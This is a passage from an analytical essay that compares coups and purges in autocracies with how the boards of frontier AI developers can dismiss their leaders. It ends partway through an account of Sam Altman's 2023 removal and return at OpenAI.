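By 1964, Khrushchev had alienated many of the officials who had saved him. New rules required regular turnover on party committees, and in 1962 he had split most regional party organisations into industrial and agricultural halves, so many regional secretaries lost part of their territory.

Leonid Brezhnev, Nikolai Podgorny and their fellow plotters spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee one by one. They recruited the KGB chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, whose agency was supposed to uncover such plots, and secured the agreement of the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky.

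On 12 October, Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea, and called him back to Moscow for a meeting. Semichastny met him at the airport the next day. His colleagues in the Presidium criticised him at length. This time he had nobody to appeal to, because the plotters had already gathered the Central Committee to confirm their decision. He agreed to resign on 14 October. The committee accepted his resignation the same day, officially because of his age and health, and elected Brezhnev in his place.

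Plotters need more than a majority in a small body if a larger body can reverse its decision. In 1957, officials who might have accepted the Presidium's vote against Khrushchev had good reason to wait for the Central Committee to vote. In 1964, they knew that both bodies would decide the same way. The comparison cannot show how much the formal rules mattered on their own, because the army and the KGB were on the winning side both times. If Zhukov had sided with the majority in 1957, many Central Committee members might not have reached Moscow in time to help Khrushchev.

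Winning over a larger body also makes a plot harder to hide. If each person the plotters approach has a 1% chance of reporting them, approaching six people carries a 6% risk of exposure, and approaching 100 carries a 63% risk. The 1964 plot leaked that autumn, when a former bodyguard of one of the people involved warned Khrushchev's son, who told his father. Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into the warning and went on holiday.

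## How rulers purge and exclude rivals

Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him in 1964 partly because he had given several of them the posts they used against him. Any ruler who shares power runs this risk. If he keeps his rivals out of government, they can't turn its troops and money against him, but they also have less reason to leave him in office.

### The danger of including rivals

Giving a rival a government post to keep him loyal can also help him depose the ruler, which is called the threat-enhancing effect. In Chad, a 1979 peace agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, who were supposed to merge their forces into one army. Before the forces merged, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, turned his troops on the government, and he took power in 1982.

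According to Meng and colleagues, a ruler will share power only if his rivals can punish him for excluding them, if they would rather keep their share than stage a coup, and if he is willing to accept what he loses by sharing it. Rivals can punish him without violence. Merchants in medieval Europe could hide their wealth from the king, so many monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. People without soldiers can therefore force a ruler to share power if he needs something that they can withhold or take elsewhere.

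Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses a formal model to show why a ruler who could prevent a revolt by sharing power might prefer the revolt. Researchers often assume that rulers put survival above everything else, which implies that such a ruler would always share power.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose governing is worth 100, fighting destroys 20 of that, and excluded rivals would win a revolt with probability 0.3. Money alone will not stop them from revolting, because they expect the ruler to stop paying once the danger has passed. If he excludes them and fights, he can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56. If he gives them posts instead, their chance of winning a fight rises to 0.5, so he must give them 0.5 × 80 = 40 to keep them loyal. He includes them because that leaves him 60, which is more than the 56 he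 could expect from fighting.

If the posts raised the rivals' chance of winning to 60%, the ruler would have to give them 48 and would keep only 52. He would do better to fight, even with a 30% chance of losing everything. With these numbers, he includes his rivals only if the posts add less than 25 percentage points to their chance of winning.

The fight is wasteful for both sides. The rivals expect only 0.3 × 80 = 24 from it, so they would also gain from a deal that gave them 30 and left the ruler 70. But here the rivals, rather than the ruler, have a commitment problem, because they could demand 48 once they held the posts and cannot credibly promise not to.

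In Paine's full model, rivals are dangerous only occasionally, so both sides have a reason to delay. Rivals who expect to be offered posts later may accept a temporary payment now, and the ruler may postpone the offer, hoping they will. Sometimes they revolt instead, even though he would have been willing to share power.

### Trading coups for civil wars

In much of Africa, rulers' rivals have led ethnic groups large enough to fight the state. The political scientist Philip Roessler finds that excluding such groups from government lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. As Meng and colleagues report his explanation, plotters inside the government can use the state's resources, while rebels have to build an army first. Coups are therefore much more likely than rebellions to remove the ruler.

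Suppose, with invented numbers, that including a rival group creates a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and that half of these attempts succeed. Excluding the group creates an 8% chance of civil war each year, but the rebels win only one war in ten. Exclusion doubles the chance of violence, yet it cuts the ruler's yearly risk of removal from 2% to 0.8%. A ruler might reasonably choose exclusion to protect his own position, even though it is much worse for the country.

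Paine notes that members of African ethnic groups with positions in the central government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than members of groups without them. This fits Roessler's account, but rulers don't choose whom to include at random. Roessler and David Ohls argue that large groups living near the capital are the best placed to revolt, which gives a ruler the strongest reason to include them. If such groups are also unusually good at staging coups, the comparison overstates how much government posts raise the risk of a coup. A similar comparison for civil war would understate how much exclusion raises the risk, because the excluded groups would tend to be those least able to fight.

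Meng agrees that government posts make a coup easier but expects power-sharing to bring stability, because she thinks it can make the ruler's promises believable. That may depend on the country. In earlier work, Paine argued that such promises were usually less believable in countries that had contained large precolonial states, partly because of a history of wars and slave raiding.

### When rulers purge

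A ruler who has included his rivals may later want to get rid of them. Although many researchers expect him to purge when he most fears a coup, a general who is able to stage one may do so if dismissed. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who deposed him in 1971. In 1999, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif.

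Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, which is why the elite tolerate it. In Svolik's model, by contrast, allies let power grabs pass because they can't be sure what the ruler is doing. Sudduth assumes that they can see exactly what he is doing, because purges are often public. Saddam Hussein, for example, typically announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues.

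In her model, a coup would succeed with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, and winning is worth π to the elite. The ruler chooses the size of a purge, *c*, which lowers the later probability to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge takes time to work because dismissed officers keep some influence over their followers at first. The elite compare a coup now, worth *p*₁π, with waiting, worth *p*₂π/(1 + *c*). They put up with the purge as long as

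*c* ≤ *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 30% chance of success now but would have a 60% chance next year. The elite will tolerate a purge of up to *c* = 1, which halves next year's chance to 30%. The purge leaves them no worse off than if they had rebelled at once, but it makes their temporary weakness permanent. If the chances were 60% now and 30% next year, they would rebel immediately even if the ruler purged nobody.

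Sudduth argues that elites are weakest just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that the new ruler has strong support, so few officers want to join another plot until that information is out of date. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three officers from the group that had brought him to power. One of them attempted a coup, but loyal forces defeated him and he was executed.

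Sudduth tested the argument using news reports on 438 rulers in 111 autocracies between 1969 and 2003. She recorded when rulers dismissed or demoted officers and security ministers who were popular rivals, critics or suspected plotters, but left out people who had fought the ruler during the coup that brought him to power. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 yearly observations.

Rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to fall to one for about their first three years, and more likely to purge for about their first six. Other rulers were most at risk of a coup at the start of their rule, when they purged least. If fear of a coup were the main reason for purges, we would expect them to have purged most then.

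Sudduth also found that purges were more likely in years when a country's estimated coup risk was below its usual level. By a rough calculation from her results, each extra percentage point of risk lowered the odds of a more severe purge by about 9%. But she estimated the risk partly from how the ruler had come to power and how long he had served, so this result overlaps with her finding about new rulers and is weaker support than it appears.

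Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, reach the opposite conclusion, that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is high. They add that many of these purges work, so the most predictable coups never happen. In their data, the ruler's winning coalition tends to shrink when a coup is the main threat. But they measure the coalition by factors such as the independence of opposition parties and election monitors, and whether succession is closed. A ruler who bans a party would shrink his coalition by this measure even if he dismissed no generals. Sudduth's data are better evidence about purges because they record dismissals directly.

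### Zimbabwe, November 2017

On 6 November 2017, Robert Mugabe, who was 93 and had led Zimbabwe since 1980, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa. A week later, the head of the armed forces, General Constantino Chiwenga, publicly demanded an end to purges in the ruling party and warned that the army would step in. On the night of 14 November, troops took control of the capital, and an officer denied on state television that this was a military takeover. Mugabe resigned on 21 November as parliament began to impeach him. Mnangagwa became president three days later, and the ruling party stayed in power.

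Mugabe had dismissed another vice-president, Joice Mujuru, in 2014, and the army had not intervened. Her husband, a former army commander and her strongest link to the officers, had died three years earlier. Mnangagwa was a former defence minister with close allies in the army. The two dismissals fit Sudduth's claim that a purge is safe only when its targets cannot retaliate.

Her model doesn't explain why Mugabe went ahead in 2017, though. In the model, the ruler knows how strong the elite are, so he never chooses a purge that would provoke a coup. Mugabe must have misjudged the army, much as Obote and Sharif did.

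Mugabe's allies may also have had reason to act even if he had kept Mnangagwa. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say the allies turned on Mugabe because his health was declining and they feared that his wife, Grace, would succeed him. Officers close to Mnangagwa could expect to lose their posts under her, so a coup was more likely to succeed in November than later. In that situation, Sudduth's model predicts a coup with or without a purge. The dismissal may therefore have affected when the coup happened more than whether it did, although Chiwenga's complaint about purges suggests that the dismissal mattered to the army.

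A ruler's treatment of a rival after dismissing him can matter as much as the dismissal. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) finds that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have more bargaining power and better connections. These elites are dangerous if they remain free, but treating them harshly can alarm everyone else. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes how the Saudi authorities arrested Prince Mohammed bin Nayef in 2020 and charged him with treason, clearing the way for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman to succeed his father. Executing him would have risked retaliation from the royal family. Mnangagwa, by contrast, fled abroad after his dismissal and returned within about two weeks.

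### What rulers do after a failed coup

A failed coup can also leave the elite temporarily weak. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush To Personalize* that the attempt exposes the ruler's opponents and convinces him that he is not safe. Allies who stayed loyal have seen that a rival faction could displace them, so they are more willing to let him take more power. The result is personalisation, in which the ruler gathers powers that the ruling coalition used to share. Earlier research suggested that rulers might respond to a failed coup by sharing more power.

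Timoneda and colleagues measure personalisation with an index from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators, such as whether the ruler personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty and chooses the party's executive committee. In 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, the index rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the ruler survived one.

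After adjusting for income, growth, oil and military spending, the index was about 0.07 to 0.14 higher in the three years after a failed coup than in the three years before. Most of the increase was in the ruler's control of the security forces. His control of the party rose less, and that change was not statistically significant.

Over rulers' whole time in office, the estimated effect with these controls was only 0.04 to 0.06 and was not significant at the 5% level. Failed coups seem to speed up personalisation, but it is less clear that they leave rulers more powerful in the long run. The index also tends to rise with time in office, so rulers who never face a coup may partly catch up.

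In *The Morning After*, a summary on the JOP Blog, Laure Bokobza and her co-authors describe what happens to ministers after a failed coup, using data on more than 23,000 cabinet members between 1966 and 2016. They report that rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet in the following year. Defence ministers, foreign ministers, vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers were at greater risk, especially if they were new or did not belong to the ruler's party. Loyal, long-serving ministers with minor portfolios were no more likely than usual to lose their jobs.

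Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reproduced these results and found that most held up under other methods. When they compared years within the same country, rulers replaced 12 percentage points more of the cabinet after a failed coup. When they compared years under the same ruler, the difference was 7 points. The first figure is probably larger partly because rulers who face coups replace more ministers anyway.

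These figures also count every minister who left, whatever the reason. Baturo and Olar warn that research on autocracies can lump purges together with reshuffles, which may be neither a reward nor a punishment. Which ministers lost their jobs is therefore better evidence of purging than how many left.

### Whether the coup or the power grab came first

Rulers who are gathering power may provoke coups that they then survive. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 and at first governed through a council made up mostly of officers. The army chief, Tahar Zbiri, built a faction that outnumbered Boumédiène's, so in 1967 Boumédiène stopped convening the council. On 10 December, he dismissed or reassigned five of its members, including Zbiri's deputy. Four days later, Zbiri launched a coup and sent tanks towards Algiers, but forces loyal to Boumédiène stopped them.

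Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces. His score on the index rose from 0.427 to 0.59. Timoneda and colleagues use the case to illustrate personalisation after a failed coup, but the coup was a response to an earlier power grab. The index measures each country on 1 January, so the dismissals of 10 December would first appear in the 1968 score. Some of the rise that seems to follow the failed coup may therefore have come before it. A similar problem affects their Sierra Leone case, where President Siaka Stevens had begun purging officers from a rival ethnic group in 1970, several months before the failed coup of March 1971.

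Timoneda and colleagues checked for reverse causation. They found no significant increase in personalisation one, two or three years before a failed coup, and the average score fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.36. A long build-up of power is therefore an unlikely explanation. But yearly data cannot rule out a sudden power grab a few weeks or months before the coup, as in Algeria.

They also found that neither failed assassination attempts nor the outbreak of civil war led to a strong rise in personalisation. A ruler has a motive to take more power in all these situations, so motive alone is probably not enough. This supports their argument that a failed coup also gives him an opportunity by exposing his opponents inside the regime.

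Rulers who survive coups may have been different from the start, which is harder to rule out. Timoneda and colleagues compared 23 rulers who survived a coup attempt with a weighted group drawn from 39 cases in which a coup had succeeded and none had failed. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but a year after the failed coup the survivors' average was 0.06 higher. The comparison assumes that chance plays a large part in whether a coup succeeds. But Albrecht and colleagues found that coups led by elite officers succeed far more often than others. A ruler whose top officers are loyal is therefore more likely to survive a coup and better placed to take more power afterwards. Some of the gap probably comes from that loyalty and would have appeared without a failed coup.

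## Who can remove the head of an AI developer

Ben Ali needed seven doctors and a ring of troops to make Bourguiba's removal look lawful. By contrast, a company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive with an ordinary vote, and a court will uphold the decision. But shareholders usually elect the directors, so a leader who controls enough shareholder votes can remove any director who turns against him. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, differ widely in who holds these powers.

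### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had finished restructuring and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the for-profit business. The board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, whose members campaigned over the restructuring, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though it isn't the only body that can.

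The foundation could therefore replace directors who refused to dismiss Altman. But at the time of the restructuring, the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and if they refused to dismiss him, they would be unlikely to replace themselves. The foundation would be a stronger check if fewer people sat on both boards. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company after the restructuring, according to The Decoder. That was slightly more than the foundation owned, but Microsoft had no right to appoint the board.

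Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, divides control among more people. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%.

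The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the founders fill three. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the objections of the other three. However, one of the four is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to an employee vote. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

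The director in the designated seat could decide whether Amodei keeps his job, because the trust's other three directors are one vote short of a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for a dispute in which this director has the deciding vote, but only if the employees side with the founders.

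The trust's position was even weaker in October 2026, when one of its four board seats was empty. The board then consisted of the trust's three directors and three others: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the public offering.

Any four of the seven founders decide how to cast the founders' votes, so Amodei needs the support of three others (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the founders' votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share of the vote disappears once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, the founders could keep Amodei on the board even if the trust's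 directors dismissed him as chief executive.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its head is more like a minister than a ruler. Alphabet's chief executive can replace him. Alphabet's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes that elect the board.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair. He holds roughly 60% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors have the legal right to dismiss him, but he could vote them out afterwards.

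xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where even that legal right is missing. Musk holds 93.6% of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 85.1% of all votes, according to the figures that investingLive (2026) took from the company's May 2026 filing. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board, Fortune (2026) reported. Reuters journalists Wang and Binnie point out that boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive even where founders hold special shares. At SpaceX, Musk would have to vote for his own dismissal.

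| Developer | Who can dismiss the leader | Who chooses those people | Can the leader block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Group | OpenAI Foundation | Not by his own vote |
| Anthropic | Board | Trust (four seats), founders (three seats) | Not alone |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board | No |
| Meta | Board | Zuckerberg, through his votes | In practice, yes |
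| xAI | SpaceX's Class B shareholders | Nobody, since they own the shares | Yes |

In Svolik's classification, OpenAI and Anthropic look like contested autocracies, and Meta and SpaceX look like established ones. But his established rulers gained their position by taking power from allies who couldn't be sure what was happening. Investors in Meta and SpaceX could read the terms before they bought shares, and many investors accept such terms. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

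Founder control also creates a succession problem, as personal dictatorship does. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether Musk, who is 54, will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or the managers of his trusts, whom SpaceX's prospectus does not identify.

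### Who can make a dismissal stick

Formal power is the legal right to decide, and effective power is the ability to have the decision obeyed. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Employees and investors who hear that the board has dismissed a leader have to guess which side the others will take, much as Singh's garrison commanders do.

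The staff have the most direct power, because a developer without its researchers and engineers can't train its next model. They can all resign without breaking the law. At Anthropic they also have a little formal power, through special employee shares that carry votes on a few matters.

Investors can refuse to invest more, which matters most to a company about to run out of money. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by the time of the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's count, so a threat to withhold new investment would take longer to hurt it. Two of its big investors, Amazon and Google, hold shares that normally carry no votes, but they also supply it with computing capacity.

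Suppliers are powerful because frontier developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. A supplier that dislikes a new leader can't simply cancel such contracts, because they bind both sides. The supplier has more influence over the next contract, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has ordered.

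A few employees also control the administrator accounts, the code and the files that contain the trained models. A board that dismisses a leader needs these people to cut off his access the same day. If they refuse, the directors can ask a court for an order, but someone could copy or delete the files before a judge considers the request.

Governments can't normally dismiss a private company's leader, but they can make it harder for the company to keep him. In 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. State officials can also influence who holds formal power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and obtained commitments about its governance, as the OpenAI Foundation acknowledges.

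### Where the comparison with autocracies fails

A board's dismissal of its chief executive is legal, so it is not a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition, but it involves similar relationships. The leader depends on a small group of co-founders, executives and directors, he usually knows more than they do, and those who want him gone must find out who agrees with them without alerting him. The main differences are what happens when someone breaks a promise and what happens to the people who lose.

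At a company, unlike in a dictatorship, money is the easiest thing to promise credibly, because an executive can sue for shares or severance pay guaranteed by contract. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the offering, each stake is worth about $21 billion. A co-founder who quarrels with Amodei doesn't lose those shares.

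Courts do much less to protect an ally's share of the decisions than to protect his money. They may award an executive damages for breach of contract, but they rarely force a company to keep employing him. Promises about how many chips a research team will get, or whether a safety team can delay a release, are often not written into a contract. The commitment problem is therefore weak where allies want money and fairly strong where they want influence over what the company builds.

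Executives who lose a struggle over the leadership also have much less to lose than a ruler's allies, since they don't go to prison. In the earlier illustration, the allies stood to gain or lose 10, so they needed a better than even chance of winning. If executives could still gain 10 but lose only 3, in reputation and in shares they haven't yet earned, they would fight whenever their chance of winning was above about 23%.

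That calculation leaves out the jobs they could take elsewhere. Suppose that leaving quietly is worth *e* to them, that leaving after a lost fight is worth *e* − 3, and that winning is still worth 10. They fight only if their chance of winning is above

3 / (13 − *e*).

If a competitor offers them something worth 8, they need a 60% chance of winning, more than the plotters in the dictatorship needed. They are more likely to mount a challenge when losing is safe, but less likely when they have a good outside offer, because they have less to gain by staying to fight. Albert Hirschman argued similarly in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to try to change it.

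Opponents of the leader can therefore leave instead of attempting a coup. This may suit him well, since he doesn't have to purge them. A threat by most of the staff to leave at once is more dangerous to him, because their departure could destroy the company's value within days. Such a threat requires coordination, but employees can organise openly and risk little by signing a letter.

Unlike members of a politburo, directors also owe legal duties to the company. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. This gives directors room either to dismiss a profitable leader they consider dangerous or to keep him, because balancing several interests seldom requires one particular decision.

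The monitoring problem is smaller where accountants can check the leader's claims. If a chief executive says there is no money for bonuses, others can check the audited accounts, which serve much the same purpose as Boix and Svolik's council. No comparable audit covers everything a director might want to know about a new model's dangers. Most directors work part-time and rely on the leader and his staff for that information.

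### Research on boards and dismissal

Studies of ordinary companies avoid many of these differences because those companies' leaders face courts, shareholders and competing employers. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) models how a chief executive gains influence over the board that is supposed to supervise him.

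In their model, the directors learn about the chief executive's ability from the company's results. If the results are good, they think he would be hard to replace, and he can use that to bargain over his pay and who fills vacant board seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect him to earn the company $100 million a year more than the best available replacement. They would give up a lot to keep him, including some of the board's independence. If poor results cut the expected advantage to $5 million, he has little to bargain with, and the next vacancy is more likely to go to someone independent.

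Directors who are friendlier to a chief executive investigate him less, so he becomes harder to dismiss. The model predicts that a board's independence will tend to decline the longer he stays. Unlike the allies in Svolik's model, these directors knowingly give up some of their power because they value the leader. This seems to describe a successful technology company better than Svolik's model does, at least until the directors realise they have given up too much.

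In *Co-opted Boards*, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. It averaged a little under half from 1996 to 2010. Where the share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance, and their pay was higher. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive explained how well a board monitored him better than the total number of independent directors did.

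Ability may explain part of this pattern. Good chief executives last longer, so more directors join under them, and a board has less reason to dismiss them after one bad year. The same problem arises with long-serving dictators. But the result about independent directors is harder to explain by ability, and it suggests that formal independence is a poor guide to whether a director will act.

The measure works less well for companies whose founders still run them, because nearly every director joined after the leader. At Anthropic in October 2026, four of the six directors (67%) had joined after Amodei became chief executive. The trust had chosen three of those four, and he cannot remove them. The figure exaggerates his influence over the board if the trustees chose independently, but it may be about right if they relied heavily on his advice.

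Boards rarely dismiss chief executives, even though they can do so legally and safely. Large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor fitted a model to this rate in which directors learn about a chief executive's ability. The model produces a rate that low only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment, such as directors' personal reluctance to dismiss a chief executive, rather than to real costs for shareholders.

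Kim and Sudduth estimated that the yearly chance of an attempted palace coup in autocracies with a supporting party was almost the same, at 1.9%. The two figures measure different things, since some coup attempts fail and some forced resignations at companies look voluntary. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a lawful procedure makes removal common.

### Why removal matters more at a frontier AI developer

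The chief executive of a frontier AI developer decides, subject to the board, what its most capable models are trained to do, who may use them and which safeguards apply. Whoever wins a struggle over the leadership gains control of those models. As the models become able to do more of a company's or a government's work, people have more reason to fight for that control.

The power to remove a leader can restrain one who wants to release a dangerous model or use one for his own ends. At Anthropic that restraint is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, who supervise the executives, who decide how to build and release the models. The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power because it can halt a model's release without dismissing anyone.

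A faction could use the same power to take over the company. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so if they decide by majority, three of the five could gradually fill the trust with people who agree with them and then use its board seats to install a leader of their choice. Anthropic's filing covers the possibility that the trust's share ends up with someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose, but those rules would help only if someone enforced them against the new directors.

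The employee vote on the designated seat makes such a takeover harder, but it could also stop honest trustees from removing a leader who is popular with his staff. Any check on the people who can dismiss a leader involves this trade-off. SpaceX favours the leader almost entirely, so no faction of directors can take the company from Musk or restrain him by threatening to dismiss him.

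## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the attempt failed by Powell and Thyne's rule for coups, which counts a coup as successful only if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

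Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. The witnesses recalled events from more than a year earlier, and several had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, valued his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had since co-founded an AI startup.

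In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### What the directors could see

Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified in court that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had objected to not being told beforehand.

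The directors learned other things by accident. At a dinner, other guests asked D'Angelo about OpenAI's startup fund. He emailed colleagues to find out how it worked and learned from their replies that Altman owned it. Toner said in her deposition that this mattered to her because Altman sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI and had not disclosed the fund (Heath 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he replied that he made no money from it.

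The directors also relied on Altman for information about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that reviewed new models. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4, but Toner later found out that it had approved only one. He also did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

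This closely resembles the monitoring problem that Svolik describes. Each sign had a possible innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and Altman may not have thought it important enough to report. But the directors had no way to check, because nearly everything they knew about the company came from him or his staff. Audited accounts would not have helped, since most of their questions were about safety reviews and product releases.

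Two disputes were about control of the board. In one, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and seemed to need to step down. Quora's product Poe used language models from several developers, but the board had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing models would disqualify a director. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason. She concluded that the two were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become more active in supervising the company.

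The board also spent months trying to add an AI safety expert as a director. It considered four candidates, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. According to Toner, Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, and the board deadlocked. Altman had ordinary reasons to want such people, since OpenAI had just become a large business, but to the independent directors he seemed to be choosing his own supervisors.

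### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he objected to calling this "planning", because removing Altman had not seemed feasible until late 2023. He was waiting for a board on which most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

Early in 2023 the board had nine members. Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd all left that year, for separate reasons that had nothing to do with Altman. Their departures created the opportunity to remove him, because Sutskever and the three independent directors now held four of six seats, a majority they would not have had on the nine-member board.

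The four could easily have lost their majority, since the board would have split three to three if one of them had left and a friend of Altman's had taken the seat. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising its competitor Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her position with Altman and at one point supported asking her to leave. McCauley testified that Altman had also misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously go.

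The commitment problem implies that allies who expect to lose their power to remove a ruler have a reason to use it while they still can. That fits the directors' haste in November, but it is an inference from the count of board votes. Sutskever instead said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

### The memo and its main source

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. He then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

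Sutskever sent the memo about Altman to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Plotters in an autocracy have the same fear, although Altman could have threatened only his opponents' board seats or jobs.

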